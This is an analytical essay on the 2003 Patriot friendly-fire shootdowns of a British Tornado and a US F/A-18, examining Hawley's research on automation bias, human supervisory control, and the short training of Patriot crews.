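The team set out that research in a series of reports. The first, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley and colleagues, 2005), was an introduction for commanders, designers and trainers. The Army official who managed requirements for Patriot and similar systems then asked for two more detailed reports to show the air defense community "what right looks like". *Developing Effective Human Supervisory Control for Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley and Mares, 2006) covers design. Preparing crews is the subject of *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, which the two wrote with Giammanco in the same year. These reports are largely reviews of existing work. Most of the evidence in the 2005 report comes from laboratories, aircraft cockpits and factories, and the team used its own judgment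 in applying it to Patriot crews.

Part of the trouble begins when designers give the machine everything it can do and leave the rest to people, which is a common approach. The remaining tasks may be too much work or, less obviously, too little, and they may not add up to a coherent job. An operator left with unrelated tasks has difficulty building a mental model of how the process works and how it will respond to a given action. Without that model, the operator cannot tell when the process is going wrong. Hawley and colleagues describe this incoherence as a subtler problem than overload and say it makes people unlikely to be able to take over when the machine fails.

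Patriot's automatic mode gave operators particularly few ways to influence the engagement logic. A "decision leverage point", in Hawley's term, might let an operator correct a doubtful classification and leave the rest of the battle to the computer. Without one, the operator mostly has to choose between letting an engagement continue and stopping it, and stopping it is a drastic step if the track might be a real missile. An operator who is 80 percent sure that a track is a missile, and who can neither test the other 20 percent nor slow the process down, has good reason to let the system fire.

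People are also bad at watching for rare errors. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Patriot crews kept watch for much longer. In an email to the laboratory, Major General Vane asked how to get vigilance at the right moment out of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

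Vigilance explains less about the two shootdowns than Vane's question suggests. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol promptly and, according to FlightGlobal, had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile only the day before. The tactical director also responded to the false track. In the public accounts, nobody was asleep at the console or missed a warning. The crews saw what the computer displayed and acted on it, but they lacked a reason to disbelieve it or the time to find one.

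The slow return to a task fits better. People who take over from a computer have to rebuild their situation awareness before they can use it. Hawley reads Vane's "one minute of panic" as a description of Patriot crews scrambling to do that. With a minute or less available, rebuilding it may take all the time they have. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was worse off because, without its data links, it had no wider picture to return to.

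These difficulties stem from a contradiction that Hawley and colleagues take from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers install an automatic system because it presumably does the job better than a person, then keep a person there to check that it is working correctly. That person must know what correct behavior would be, which takes a high level of expertise and displays designed for the purpose. If designers could specify correct behavior completely, a computer could carry it out faster and more reliably than any operator, and no operator would be needed. People add value in the ambiguous cases that nobody specified, which are also the cases they have the least chance to practice in routine operation.

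The 2005 report cites an experiment on a simulated command and control task in which automation failures did more damage when the system had previously been more reliable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have been affected in the same way, because it had seen its system identify and destroy a real missile the day before.

The team concluded that supervision works only when a skilled operator stays in fairly continuous and meaningful contact with the process. They acknowledged that this seems to defeat the purpose of automation, which is often to free the operator from that contact. Hawley later called this problem the "Catch-22" of supervisory control, borrowing from the psychologist James Reason.

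Some of the team's design advice applies directly to the F/A-18 shootdown. They wrote that operators should always get clear feedback about the consequences of a control action, such as the "are you sure?" message in ordinary office software. The system should tolerate common slips without serious disruption, and it should be clear whether people or the computer is responsible for a given action. The ready order met none of these conditions. The director learned what the order would do only after it had taken effect, and the director and the computer each made part of the decision to fire. Hawley and colleagues also warned that automation moves human error to a higher level, where its consequences can be greater. In this case, a misunderstanding at the battalion post affected every battery that received the order, and the first launcher to respond fired.

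### Applying the test of positive human control

According to Hawley, systems such as Patriot have operated for about 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control" that no one has clearly defined. Developers and users, he writes, confidently claim to meet it even when that means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". However, the statute he cites applies only to command systems for strategic missile defense. It forbids them from firing on missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, early in flight, without an affirmative human decision. Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, so the quoted text does not appear to cover it. Hawley's complaint about the missing definition still holds, because designers cannot work to a requirement that nobody has defined.

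Hawley's team proposed its own test, "effective human supervisory control", which requires that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision on whether to fire. Hawley adds that a crew fails the test if it accepts the system's recommendations uncritically. To pass, he writes in Armed Forces Journal, a crew needs the technical means to achieve adequate situation awareness and enough expertise to understand the available information. He says adequate situation awareness takes far more than icons on a screen.

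Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, arrived at similar requirements after studying 28 air defense systems and looking more closely at four that had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. Both are international relations scholars who support a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue that operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the machine's decision. They treat the ability to abort an attack as an additional requirement, so a veto alone would not satisfy them.

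If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did approve the shot, it had a veto on paper, since people made the decision and had up to a minute to do so. But the crew could not use that veto meaningfully, because it had no data link to the battalion, lacked one set of identification codes, and had no evidence independent of the computer's analysis. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as fully trained but says its training had concentrated on generic threats, with too little on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. "Uncritical acceptance" would be a harsh description, because the crew had very little basis for questioning the computer. The main failure was in the conditions that others had set for the decision, including the criteria, the rules and the incomplete equipment.

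In the F/A-18 incident, nobody made the decision that the test concerns. According to Hawley, the director decided to prepare, and the computer's logic turned the preparation into a launch. The standby arrangement was meant to give people the final say, but it failed because the person using it did not know, or did not remember, which mode the batteries were in, a failure of situation awareness about the crew's own weapon. The crew could still abort, and the board of inquiry thought that was sufficient. Under the team's test it was not, because the director was still catching up with an action the system had already taken.

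The test measures how a crew reached a decision, so a crew can fail it and still shoot at the right target. Hawley does not discuss this awkward consequence. The 2005 report describes Patriot's successful engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars as fully automatic, with operators monitoring. If so, the crews that hit nine Iraqi missiles in 2003 probably had no more control, in the team's sense, than those that hit two friendly aircraft. Anyone who wants to apply the test to every launch therefore has to explain what would be lost in the engagements that went well.

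### The reply from saturation attacks

The strongest argument for automatic mode is that a crew that examined every track in a saturation attack would fall behind.

Hawley concedes most of this. He writes that he does not oppose highly automated air defenses and that some situations, such as large missile attacks, clearly require them. He also describes the opposite of the 2003 error, in which operators can trust the automation too little and supervise it so closely that it cannot respond as the attack requires. He asks for "prudent use", in which crews learn from experience when they can rely on the system and when a track needs a closer look.

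After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defense, without specific permission. Hawley thinks this closer control was often unworkable against ballistic missiles, because permission would take too long, and that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

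The saturation argument applies much less to the two shootdowns themselves. In each public account the crew was dealing with a single reported missile, and the large attacks that would have justified automatic mode never came. A crew seeing one track cannot know whether nine more will follow, which is a reason to keep automatic mode quickly available, but a weaker reason to leave it on through weeks in which friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one.

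Even with Hawley's concession, someone must choose, before or during an attack, when to hand the decision over to the computer. Hawley writes that reliably supervising a complex automated system is in many respects an unreasonable thing to expect of people, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job. Bode and Watts likewise consider rigorous training necessary but not sufficient, and they conclude that air defense operators are unintentionally "set up to fail".

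## The 2004 assessment and its explanation of the shootdowns

### What Vane asked for

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that Major General Vane had read the boards of inquiry's conclusions and was convinced that human performance was part of the problem. He emailed a question about vigilance, which the laboratory's representative at Fort Bliss passed to Hawley's director. The director forwarded it to Hawley in Maryland with the comment "???" and remarked that Hawley did not seem surprised by the shootdowns. Hawley, who later called them "incidents waiting to happen", said he was not. The two men then traveled to Fort Bliss to meet Vane.

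Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and a resulting "absolute trust in automation". The complaint about vigilance gave the Patriot Vigilance project its name. Hawley's team quoted Vane as saying "absolute trust" in its 2006 and 2007 reports, but the phrase became "unwarranted trust" in Hawley's 2011 article. The later wording is easier to defend because it means only that crews relied on the system more than its record justified, not that they never doubted it.

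Vane wanted to know "how we got to the OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom] incidents". Hawley took this to mean how the air defense branch had reached a point where such shootdowns were "almost inevitable". Vane did not want another analysis of the incidents themselves, which the boards had already provided.

The request influenced the answer, because asking how an organization reached a certain point leads people to look for causes in its history. Vane had also named trust in automation as a problem before the work began. Hawley, who in Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* calls himself the project's technical lead, remembers warning against automatic mode since 1992. Both men may have been right, but they expected much of the conclusion before the team had collected any evidence.

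### How the team worked

The team spent most of the summer and fall of 2004 on the assessment and briefed Vane in October. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed "knowledgeable personnel in the Ft. Bliss area", and watched Patriot training and operations. They called the work a "root cause analysis" in 2006 and a "critical incident assessment" in 2007.

Hawley cites two textbooks as guides. The team took the logic model, a diagram that arranges causes and effects in a chain, from Robert Yin's book on case studies. The other textbook was Sidney Dekker's guide to investigating human error. Dekker treats an operator's mistake as a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, so an investigator who follows him will tend to look beyond the operator for causes.

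These are ordinary methods for studying an accident, which nobody can rerun, but they gave the team no controlled measurements of crews. The published accounts describe no experiment in which Patriot operators had to spot a misclassified track, and no comparison with crews that had handled doubtful tracks well. Even the technical report on those months' work, *The Human Side of Automation* by Hawley and colleagues, is mostly a review of earlier research.

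It is also unclear whether the team spoke to the soldiers who were on duty during the shootdowns. Four published descriptions of the interviews mention only knowledgeable personnel, without saying whether these included the crews. The boards' files may well have contained statements from the crews, as the British inquiry's did, but those would have covered only what earlier investigators thought to ask. The team wanted to know whether operators had trusted the machine uncritically, and the best way to find out would have been to ask them whether they had doubted the label on the screen.

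### The chain of causes

Hawley's 2007 review sets out the logic model, which he describes as explanatory "in a broad, conceptual manner" rather than as a step-by-step account of what the operators did.

The chain begins with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions and users adopt the result without enough regard for the effect on human performance. The operators are then left with whatever the computer cannot handle. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers paid little explicit attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether people could reasonably do them, how to train people for them, or how they would affect the reliability of crew and machine together. Catching a wrong label is one such task, and no test had established whether operators could do it.

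Some documentary support for this link came from a later phase of the project, after the October briefing. The Army's requirements manager for Patriot asked Hawley how 20 years of MANPRINT work could have missed the problems, and Hawley's team reviewed the available assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s. The early ones dealt mostly with controls, displays and symbols, and the methods changed little as Patriot became more automated. None of the documents discussed the crews' weakening control over the system or their growing need for expertise. This is good evidence that the specialists responsible for raising such issues did not do so in writing, but weaker evidence about what they or the designers had noticed. Hawley acknowledges that he cannot be certain they missed the issues completely.

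In Hawley's model, unacknowledged faults, chiefly the misclassified tracks, were one of two things that made the effects of this design worse. Hawley's evidence for these faults comes from the operational tests. The Defense Science Board separately reported a related fault in the friend-or-foe equipment, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The Board said it "remains puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

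The other was a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley, writing in Armed Forces Journal, attributes the phrase to the Army's board of inquiry, which was criticizing both Patriot's developers and its users. The link therefore rests on an official finding, although the public knows of that finding only through Hawley. Investigators can document that developers kept looking for technical fixes, but whether they did so out of blind faith is a matter of interpretation.

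The next link is Patriot training, which the board criticized for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley explains how drills could contribute to misplaced trust. A crew that performs its routines well believes it is ready for combat, and evaluations that test the same routines reinforce that belief. Neither the crew nor its commander learns how the crew would cope with a situation outside the drill. This part of the chain is the best documented, because the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system.

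There is less public evidence of inexperience. Hawley writes that the branch tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the battery van and the battalion post, but he cites no figure or board finding for this when he sets out the model. In 2011 he added that the team had found Patriot units "very turbulent places personnelwise", which he attributed to two ongoing wars, routine transfers and the Army's personnel system. The team made these observations in 2004 or later, when the war in Iraq had increased turnover, so they are only indirect evidence about who was at the consoles in March 2003.

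The last step in the explanation is automation bias. Hawley argues that the earlier conditions had made crews prone to it before Patriot fired its first missile of the war. This step rests mainly on judgment. The team knew from research that such conditions can produce the bias, and it knew that the crews had accepted false information. But a crew with no other information will also accept a wrong label, and that explains the decision to shoot down the Tornado at least as well as bias does.

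There is evidence from outside Hawley's team of bias in the F/A-18 shootdown. CNA (2018), a research organization that analyzes military operations, published a short account based on a 2005 study by its analyst Larry Lewis. An American radar plane was tracking two F/A-18s and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it classified them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with the radar plane's. The operator was not monitoring the available information, which included the friendly identification. Patriot then misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the firing units into operate mode without examining the track information, and the system fired a few seconds later.

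CNA describes what the operator failed to check but does not explain why. Automation bias would cause lapses like these, but so would a heavy workload. Lack of time may also have contributed after the false label appeared.

CNA's account also conflicts with Hawley's later version, in which there was no object behind the false missile track. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, describes a mechanism that might reconcile the two. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile tracks. The false track may therefore have come from radars following a real jet.

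### Why the team placed the roots above the crews

Hawley warned against laying too much blame on the operators or their supporting staff, because concept developers, software engineers, writers of procedures, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years earlier. If the Army had replaced both crews with others from the same units, the software, the drills and the faith in the system would not have changed. The team also looked beyond the crews because it wanted to identify changes the Army could make, and punishing one crew would do little to prepare the next.

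The argument explains why Patriot units were vulnerable better than it explains the two shootdowns. The Defense Science Board reports that up to 40 US fire units took part in the war. They shared the same basic system and training tradition, but a Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in only two incidents. The argument gives good reasons to expect such a mistake somewhere in the force, but it cannot explain why it happened to these crews on these days because it leaves out details such as the Tornado's faulty identification equipment and the battery's missing communications gear.

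The Defense Science Board first discussed the failure of the identification equipment, then the lack of a shared air picture among the coalition's systems, and only then Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Its explanation differs from the team's partly because Vane had asked the team specifically about human performance. The difference also means that the team's model does not fully explain why three aircrew died.

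*Machine Failing* looks at an earlier period, when the Army was buying Patriot's software. Patriot's main contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which one stage of development follows another and users give most of their feedback near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. The article quotes a finding by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that the Army had gone ahead with production in earlier stages of Patriot's development "even though test results identified major problems". That finding supports the team's claim about design, but for much of the rest of its Patriot case the article relies on Hawley, whom its author interviewed in 2022.

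*Machine Failing* disagrees with Hawley about the value of experience. It argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to override the computer. This is persuasive for the Tornado, but less so for the F/A-18 if CNA's account is correct. In that account, information identifying the jets as friendly was available before the false label appeared, and a more skilled operator might have been following it.

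### Two recommendations and the Board's agreement

The team gave Vane two recommendations for the Army in October 2004. The first was to re-examine its automation concepts, operators' roles and command relationships so that soldiers, not the system, make the final decision to fire. The second was to develop more effective crews and command teams, above all for air battle operations, which consist of judging tracks and deciding whether to shoot.

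In the 2006 training report, Hawley and colleagues' recommendation on control was to redefine the operators' roles to provide "meaningful human oversight". By 2007 the recommendation also covered automation concepts and command relationships. The later version would take considerably more work to carry out, because the Army could redefine a role by rewriting a manual, while new automation concepts might mean rewriting Patriot's software.

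In its recommendation on crews, the team deliberately used the word "expertise" instead of "training". By expertise it meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using extensive technical and tactical knowledge. Hawley writes that this takes job-focused training, suitable experience, mentoring by experts and, above all, time. Longer courses alone would therefore not satisfy the recommendation if the Army kept moving operators to other posts before they had mastered the work. The team was partly repeating an official conclusion, because the call to "re-look the level of expertise" came from the Army's board of inquiry.

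The recommendations depend on each other. Hawley writes that extensive automation combined with poorly trained operators can produce "a de facto fully automated system", and an expert operator with poor displays and few ways to intervene is not much better off.

Hawley's team quotes two supporting passages from the Defense Science Board's classified report. In the first, the Board says Patriot should move toward "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", which would give operators awareness and control of engagements. In the second, it recommends training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares add that reproducing the 2003 anomalies in a simulator would not be enough, because the next war will bring different ones.

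Neither passage appears in the Board's public summary. The summary does support the recommendation on control. In it, the Board calls for "more operator involvement and control" and for changes in software, displays and training to make this possible. The summary covers expertise much more briefly, so the evidence that the Board agreed about expertise comes mainly from the extracts Hawley's team chose to publish.

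Hawley writes that the Board "reinforced" his team's conclusions a month after the October briefing to Vane. But the Board's task force began meeting in August 2003 and finished in June 2004, several months before that briefing, so it cannot have taken its conclusions from it. The task force also had its own sponsors, two senior Pentagon offices. According to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), its assignment covered Patriot's whole performance in the war, including training, personnel management and the causes of all the fratricide incidents. The Army Research Laboratory does not appear on the task force's list of briefings.

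The two groups shared some sources. An official from the Army's missile defense program office, who was also the task force's government adviser, gave five of its seven opening briefings. The task force later heard about the Army Inspector General's investigation. Colonel Rob Jassey, the Army's requirements manager for Patriot, briefed the task force on the friendly fire incidents and returned in March 2004 to discuss training. He later asked Hawley's team to continue its project for a second year. Ideas could have passed between the groups through people like him, but there is no evidence that they did.

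The task force also heard from Air Force investigators, US Central Command, Raytheon and Larry Lewis of CNA. After hearing from this wider range of witnesses, it agreed with the team that operators needed more control. This makes it less likely that the team's recommendation merely reflected what Hawley had believed since 1992. But it adds little to the evidence for automation bias, because the Board's public summary contains no new information about what the crews knew or thought.

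### What two shootdowns in 11 engagements can show

Hawley writes that Vane asked for help because of an "unacceptable" fratricide rate of 18 percent, or two in 11 engagements. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 percent to 52 percent (an exact 95 percent confidence interval).

Even this interval assumes that the 11 engagements were independent and equally likely to be fratricides, which is doubtful because the targets included both ballistic missiles and returning jets. *Machine Failing* gives a rate of three in 12, or 25 percent, by adding the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. That figure is a misleading measure of Patriot's mistakes because Patriot did not fire at the F-16.

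The fratricide rate also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have fallen to about 2 percent, although the crews would have been no better at recognizing friendly aircraft.

Dividing the shootdowns by the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties gives a very different result, about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. This figure is also flawed, because some flights never came near a Patriot unit and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

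Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, from a Washington research institute, treats this as a problem of false positives. When real targets are rare, a small error rate among everything else can produce a large share of the alarms. If *N* is the number of friendly sorties, *f* the chance that a sortie produces a false missile label, and *M* the number of real missiles, all of them labeled correctly, then the expected numbers give

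false share of missile labels = *fN* / (*fN* + *M*)

If, for illustration, one sortie in 10,000 produced a false label, the 41,000 sorties would produce about 4.1 false labels alongside nine correct ones, so about 31 percent of the labels would be false. The table gives this share for other assumed error rates and for a hypothetical attack by 200 missiles.

| Assumed rate of false missile labels | False labels in 41,000 sorties | False share with 9 real missiles | False share with 200 real missiles |
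|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 sorties | 0.41 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1 per 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 31% | 2% |
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 82% | 17% |

If the computer mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. In the large attack, with the same error rate, only about 2 percent would be wrong. With the same software, trusting a missile label could therefore be reasonable in one war and dangerous in another. The Board made a similar point when it called Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

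The illustration gives some support to the team's decision to examine the levels above the crews. An operator sees one track at a time and cannot tell from the screen how many friendly flights there are for each enemy missile. Commanders and planners know much more about that ratio and can use it to choose operating modes and to warn crews how often a missile label may be wrong.

Public sources report two false missile labels in 2003 that ended in a shootdown, but not how many others appeared on Patriot screens without leading to a launch. The team's claim that crews accepted the computer's output too readily would look much stronger if there were no others, because every false label would then have led to a launch. If there were 20 in total, the team would need to explain why crews or procedures caught 18 errors but missed these two.

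## How crews were trained, and how soon they were declared qualified

Operators can catch a false missile label only if they know that such labels occur and what they tend to look like on screen. Most of the 2003 crews could have learned this only in training, because Patriot had last fought in 1991.

The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board's report is classified, but these words became public because Hawley and colleagues quoted them. The Ministry of Defence also listed crew training among the factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on how air defense units had performed, names training problems as a possible contributor to the friendly fire. It dates from September 2003, months before Hawley's team began work.

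Most of the detail about what crews practiced and for how long comes from the training report that Hawley and colleagues published in March 2006. They combined research on how people become experts with what they saw and heard at Fort Bliss.

### Why drills were the wrong test

Drills work well for some of a Patriot crew's tasks. When a battery moves, its soldiers pack up the equipment, drive to a new site and set it up again, which the Army calls march order and emplacement. The steps come in a fixed order, the exceptions follow clear rules, and an evaluator can judge the result by timing the crew and counting its errors.

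An air battle has no fixed order of steps. What the crew should do next depends on what the tracks appear to be, what other units report and how much time remains, and several sequences of action may work equally well. Hawley and colleagues point out that this makes the usual measures of performance unreliable. A crew that spends 20 extra seconds asking the battalion about a doubtful track gets a worse time, although it may have made the better decision.

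Hawley and Mares explain the difference with a scheme from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Operating equipment is skill-based, following a procedure is rule-based, and solving a problem that no procedure covers is knowledge-based. They write that most Army training stresses skills and rules and overlooks the knowledge-based part of the job. They take the board's complaint about "rote drills" to mean that the air defense branch was teaching soldiers to fight an air battle in much the same way as it taught them to set up a radar.

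The Army had standards for air battle work, but each covered a single task. Hawley and colleagues argue that a trainee could meet every standard in sequence and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. In the Tornado shootdown, for example, an evaluator who separately scored the crew's friend-or-foe challenge, compliance with the rules and launch would have found little to fault. None of these steps required the crew to consider how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was, or what else could have produced the symbol on its screen.

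The British description of this crew as "fully trained" is compatible with the American board's complaint, because the crew had met a standard that was too low.

Hawley and Mares identify the standard the board had in mind as Table VIII, the entry-level certificate for a crew. Patriot units train through numbered "tables", which are groups of tasks of increasing difficulty. Interviewees often called Table VIII a "learners permit". A crew at this level can cope when things are what they appear to be, but may struggle when they are not. Hawley and Mares warn commanders not to confuse "certified" with "qualified".

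Hawley and Mares use the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure to explain what such a crew lacks. In Klein's model, experts notice cues, match them to a pattern they have met before, recall what they did then, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work; they rarely list and compare options. This method is fast enough for an air battle, but it depends on the patterns the operator has learned. Operators who have only seen missile symbols that turned out to be missiles have learned one pattern and one response, and more drilling only makes them respond faster. Hawley and Mares report no test of the model on Patriot crews, so it remains a plausible explanation borrowed from other fields.

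Ordinary training also kept crews from making mistakes they might have learned from, since people learn to solve problems partly by getting things wrong and finding out why. The Army's "crawl, walk, run" method moves trainees gradually from easy work to hard work. Hawley and colleagues, following a 2001 paper that Klein co-wrote, object that this often leaves training neither challenging nor threatening.

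### Whether crews practiced on false targets

There is no public count of how often simulated air battles before 2003 included a false missile track or a friendly aircraft labeled as a missile. Indirect evidence suggests that crews rarely encountered either.

According to Hawley, the courses never covered the known misclassification faults. The Ministry of Defence found that training for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not emphasize false alarms. The British finding is the stronger evidence because it comes from an inquiry into the shootdown itself. Both findings could be true even if the courses included an occasional false target without focusing on it.

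The Defense Science Board's later call for "unbriefed surprises" suggests that the existing simulations offered few or none. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had changed its training since the war to include incidents like those of 2003, which implies that such incidents had not been a regular part of the courses before.

Hawley and Mares reprint the task list from one battalion's certification program, along with sample forms dated 1994, but they do not say when the battalion wrote the list or whether other battalions used it. The list contains 82 tasks across 12 tables. Only 12 of the tasks are air defense operations, and those name aircraft or ballistic missiles as the threat. The others cover work such as setting up and maintaining equipment, learning symbols and procedures, planning, and reloading. No task title mentions friendly aircraft, false tracks, misclassification, or anti-radiation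 missiles. However, several tasks cover airspace orders, which help a crew recognize friendly traffic, and an instructor could have added a false track to any of the simulated battles without changing the task's title.

Each simulated battle in the program had a difficulty level. A soldier needed level 5 for the basic certificate, and crews needed level 11 for Table VIII and level 16 for Table XII, the highest. The program describes these as low-, mid- and high-intensity air battles. Intensity is a poor measure of the difficulty crews faced in the 2003 shootdowns, each of which involved a single reported missile, where the hard part was judging whether it was real. If the levels mainly measured the number and pace of targets, a crew could have reached the top of the scale without ever having to judge whether a target was real.

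### How long it took to qualify

Hawley and colleagues estimated how long a newcomer to Patriot needed to qualify for one of the two console seats in the battery van. They based their figures on conversations with specialists and acknowledge that estimates varied.

An officer spent about four months on Patriot during the basic course for new officers, then as little as four months in on-the-job training in a unit. An enlisted operator took a 19-week course, more than half of it on maintaining the equipment, and could qualify as a tactical control assistant after another four months in a unit. The schools were supposed to send soldiers to their units with the basic certificate, Table IV, but unit trainers told the team that many new arrivals, including officers, did not meet that standard.

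The team compared these times with those of the Israeli Patriot force and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which trains "en route" air traffic controllers to guide aircraft between airports.

| Position | Formal courses | Time in a unit or center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 4 months | As little as 4 months | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 19 weeks | As little as 4 months | About 9 months |
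| Israeli Patriot officer | 15 months | At least 16 months | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 4 months | 2 to 3 years | 28 to 40 months |

An Israeli officer starts as an enlisted soldier. After four months of initial training, the soldier spends between four months and a year watching in the van under supervision and doing other jobs in the battery, then trains for two more months to become a senior assistant. The best sergeants take seven months of officer courses, then return to their unit for a year of mostly simulation-based training, during which they do not serve on a crew that responds to real alerts. They finish with a two-month tactics course. During an alert, the crew in the van consists of three officers, all first lieutenants or captains. Operators take regular practical exams, and anyone who fails one comes off alert duty automatically.

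Air traffic controllers must first pass tests of aptitude and trainability. At the academy, much of the training uses simulation, with about two instructors for each student. One coaches in real time while the other checks particular skills. They then work as apprentices for two to three years, and a mentor must judge them ready before they direct traffic alone. A controller who moves to another center must restart the apprenticeship, although an experienced one may finish it faster.

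Both organizations prepare people for more than three times as long as the US Army did. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either prepares them for the right length of time, and they cite no source for the Israeli figures.

The Israeli minimum of 31 months includes a three-month basic course for officers, while the American minimum of eight counts only Patriot training. Without that course, the Israeli minimum is 28 months. An enlisted Israeli soldier could become a senior assistant after 10 months, compared with nine for an American. However, Israel did not put senior assistants on the alert crew, whereas the US Army gave one of its two console seats to an enlisted operator.

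A more serious gap in the comparison is that Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for any of these organizations. Their report does not show that Israeli crews were better at recognizing a misclassified track. If they were, selection might explain the difference as much as training time, since Israel promoted only its best sergeants and the aviation agency screened its applicants. Controllers also handle real traffic every working day, so an apprentice sees many unusual cases. No Patriot training program can copy that experience, and a Patriot operator may serve for years without a real engagement.

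### Testing the 5,000-hour benchmark

Hawley and colleagues also measured the American times against a number. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote in 1993 that turning a novice into an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. They do not convert the Army's training into hours, but a rough estimate for an enlisted operator is simple. Less than half of the 19-week course, at most 9.5 weeks, dealt with air battle operations. Four months in a unit adds about 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, this gives

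(9.5 + 17) × 40 = 1,060 hours

or about a fifth of the benchmark. The estimate is generous in one respect, because it counts every working hour in the unit as air battle practice, and soldiers in a battery have many other duties. They may also work longer weeks, but with 60-hour weeks the total is still only about 1,600 hours. In fact, 26.5 weeks contain fewer than 4,500 hours, so an operator who qualified this quickly could not have reached 5,000 even by practicing day and night.

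An officer whose four months of Patriot instruction all concerned the air battle would have had about 1,360 hours. The battalion program gave soldiers up to 270 days after arrival to reach Table XII. An enlisted operator who took all 270 days would have had about 1,900 hours, which does not close the gap either.

The shortfall is large, but the benchmark is weaker than it looks. Hawley and colleagues equate 5,000 hours with two years of full-time work, which implies a 48-hour week. At 40 hours a week, it takes about 29 months. They call the Israeli and air traffic figures consistent with this research, but those figures are calendar months that include much besides practice. Without Israel's basic officer course and the four months a new assistant spends observing and doing other jobs, the shortest Israeli path contains roughly 4,200 working hours, so by a strict count an Israeli officer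 might not meet the benchmark either.

Hawley and colleagues acknowledge that the number also depends on what counts as an expert. They cite a 1994 article by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness that gives a figure of 10,000 hours, but neither number came from studying air defense crews.

Ericsson's research introduced the idea of "deliberate practice", which is designed to improve performance, usually under a coach who corrects mistakes. Hawley and colleagues call practice "the major independent variable" in developing expertise. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), by Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald, pooled the results of 88 studies and cast doubt on so strong a claim. Differences in accumulated practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance in games and about a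 fifth in music and sports, but only around 1 percent in professions. The link was also weaker in less predictable activities, such as handling an aircraft emergency. Ericsson objected that the analysis counted many kinds of practice that lacked a teacher's guidance and so did not meet his definition.

The 2014 results are a reason not to rank Patriot operators by their hours, since air battle operations are a profession and the cases that matter are unpredictable. The results do not show that 1,060 hours are enough, because the analysis measured how closely differences in practice match differences in performance, not how much training a beginner needs to do a job safely. Almost everyone in a profession has already passed some minimum, which can make the effect of further practice look small.

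The comparison in hours shows that American operators qualified with very little practice by any published benchmark, but nobody knows how much more they would have needed to catch a false track. Finding out would require giving the same misclassified tracks to crews with different amounts of training, and none of the team's reports from these years describes such a trial. Hawley and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they write that there is "no way to avoid the 5,000 hour rule".

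The team's claims about the quality of practice are better supported. Much of the unit training they watched resembled what they call "free play", in which a crew works through a simulated battle without close supervision and gets little useful feedback. A crew training this way can repeat the same misjudgment for months without realizing it. Staff at a facility for advanced Patriot training saw the results and, according to Armed Forces Journal, frequently told the team that arriving crews needed extensive remedial work before they could use the facility. These remarks date from after the war, so they are better evidence about the training system than about the crews of 2003.

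### Why junior people sat at the consoles

Hawley observed that the branch tended to fill key crew positions with inexperienced people. Qualifying after eight or nine months would matter less if operators then stayed at the consoles for years.

An Army officer's career path helps explain this. A new lieutenant could go from the basic course to the tactical control officer's seat within months. Officers then move on to staff jobs and commands, so those who have learned the most about air battles leave the console and new lieutenants replace them. At 40 hours a week, even an operator who did nothing but air battle work would need well over two years to accumulate 5,000 hours.

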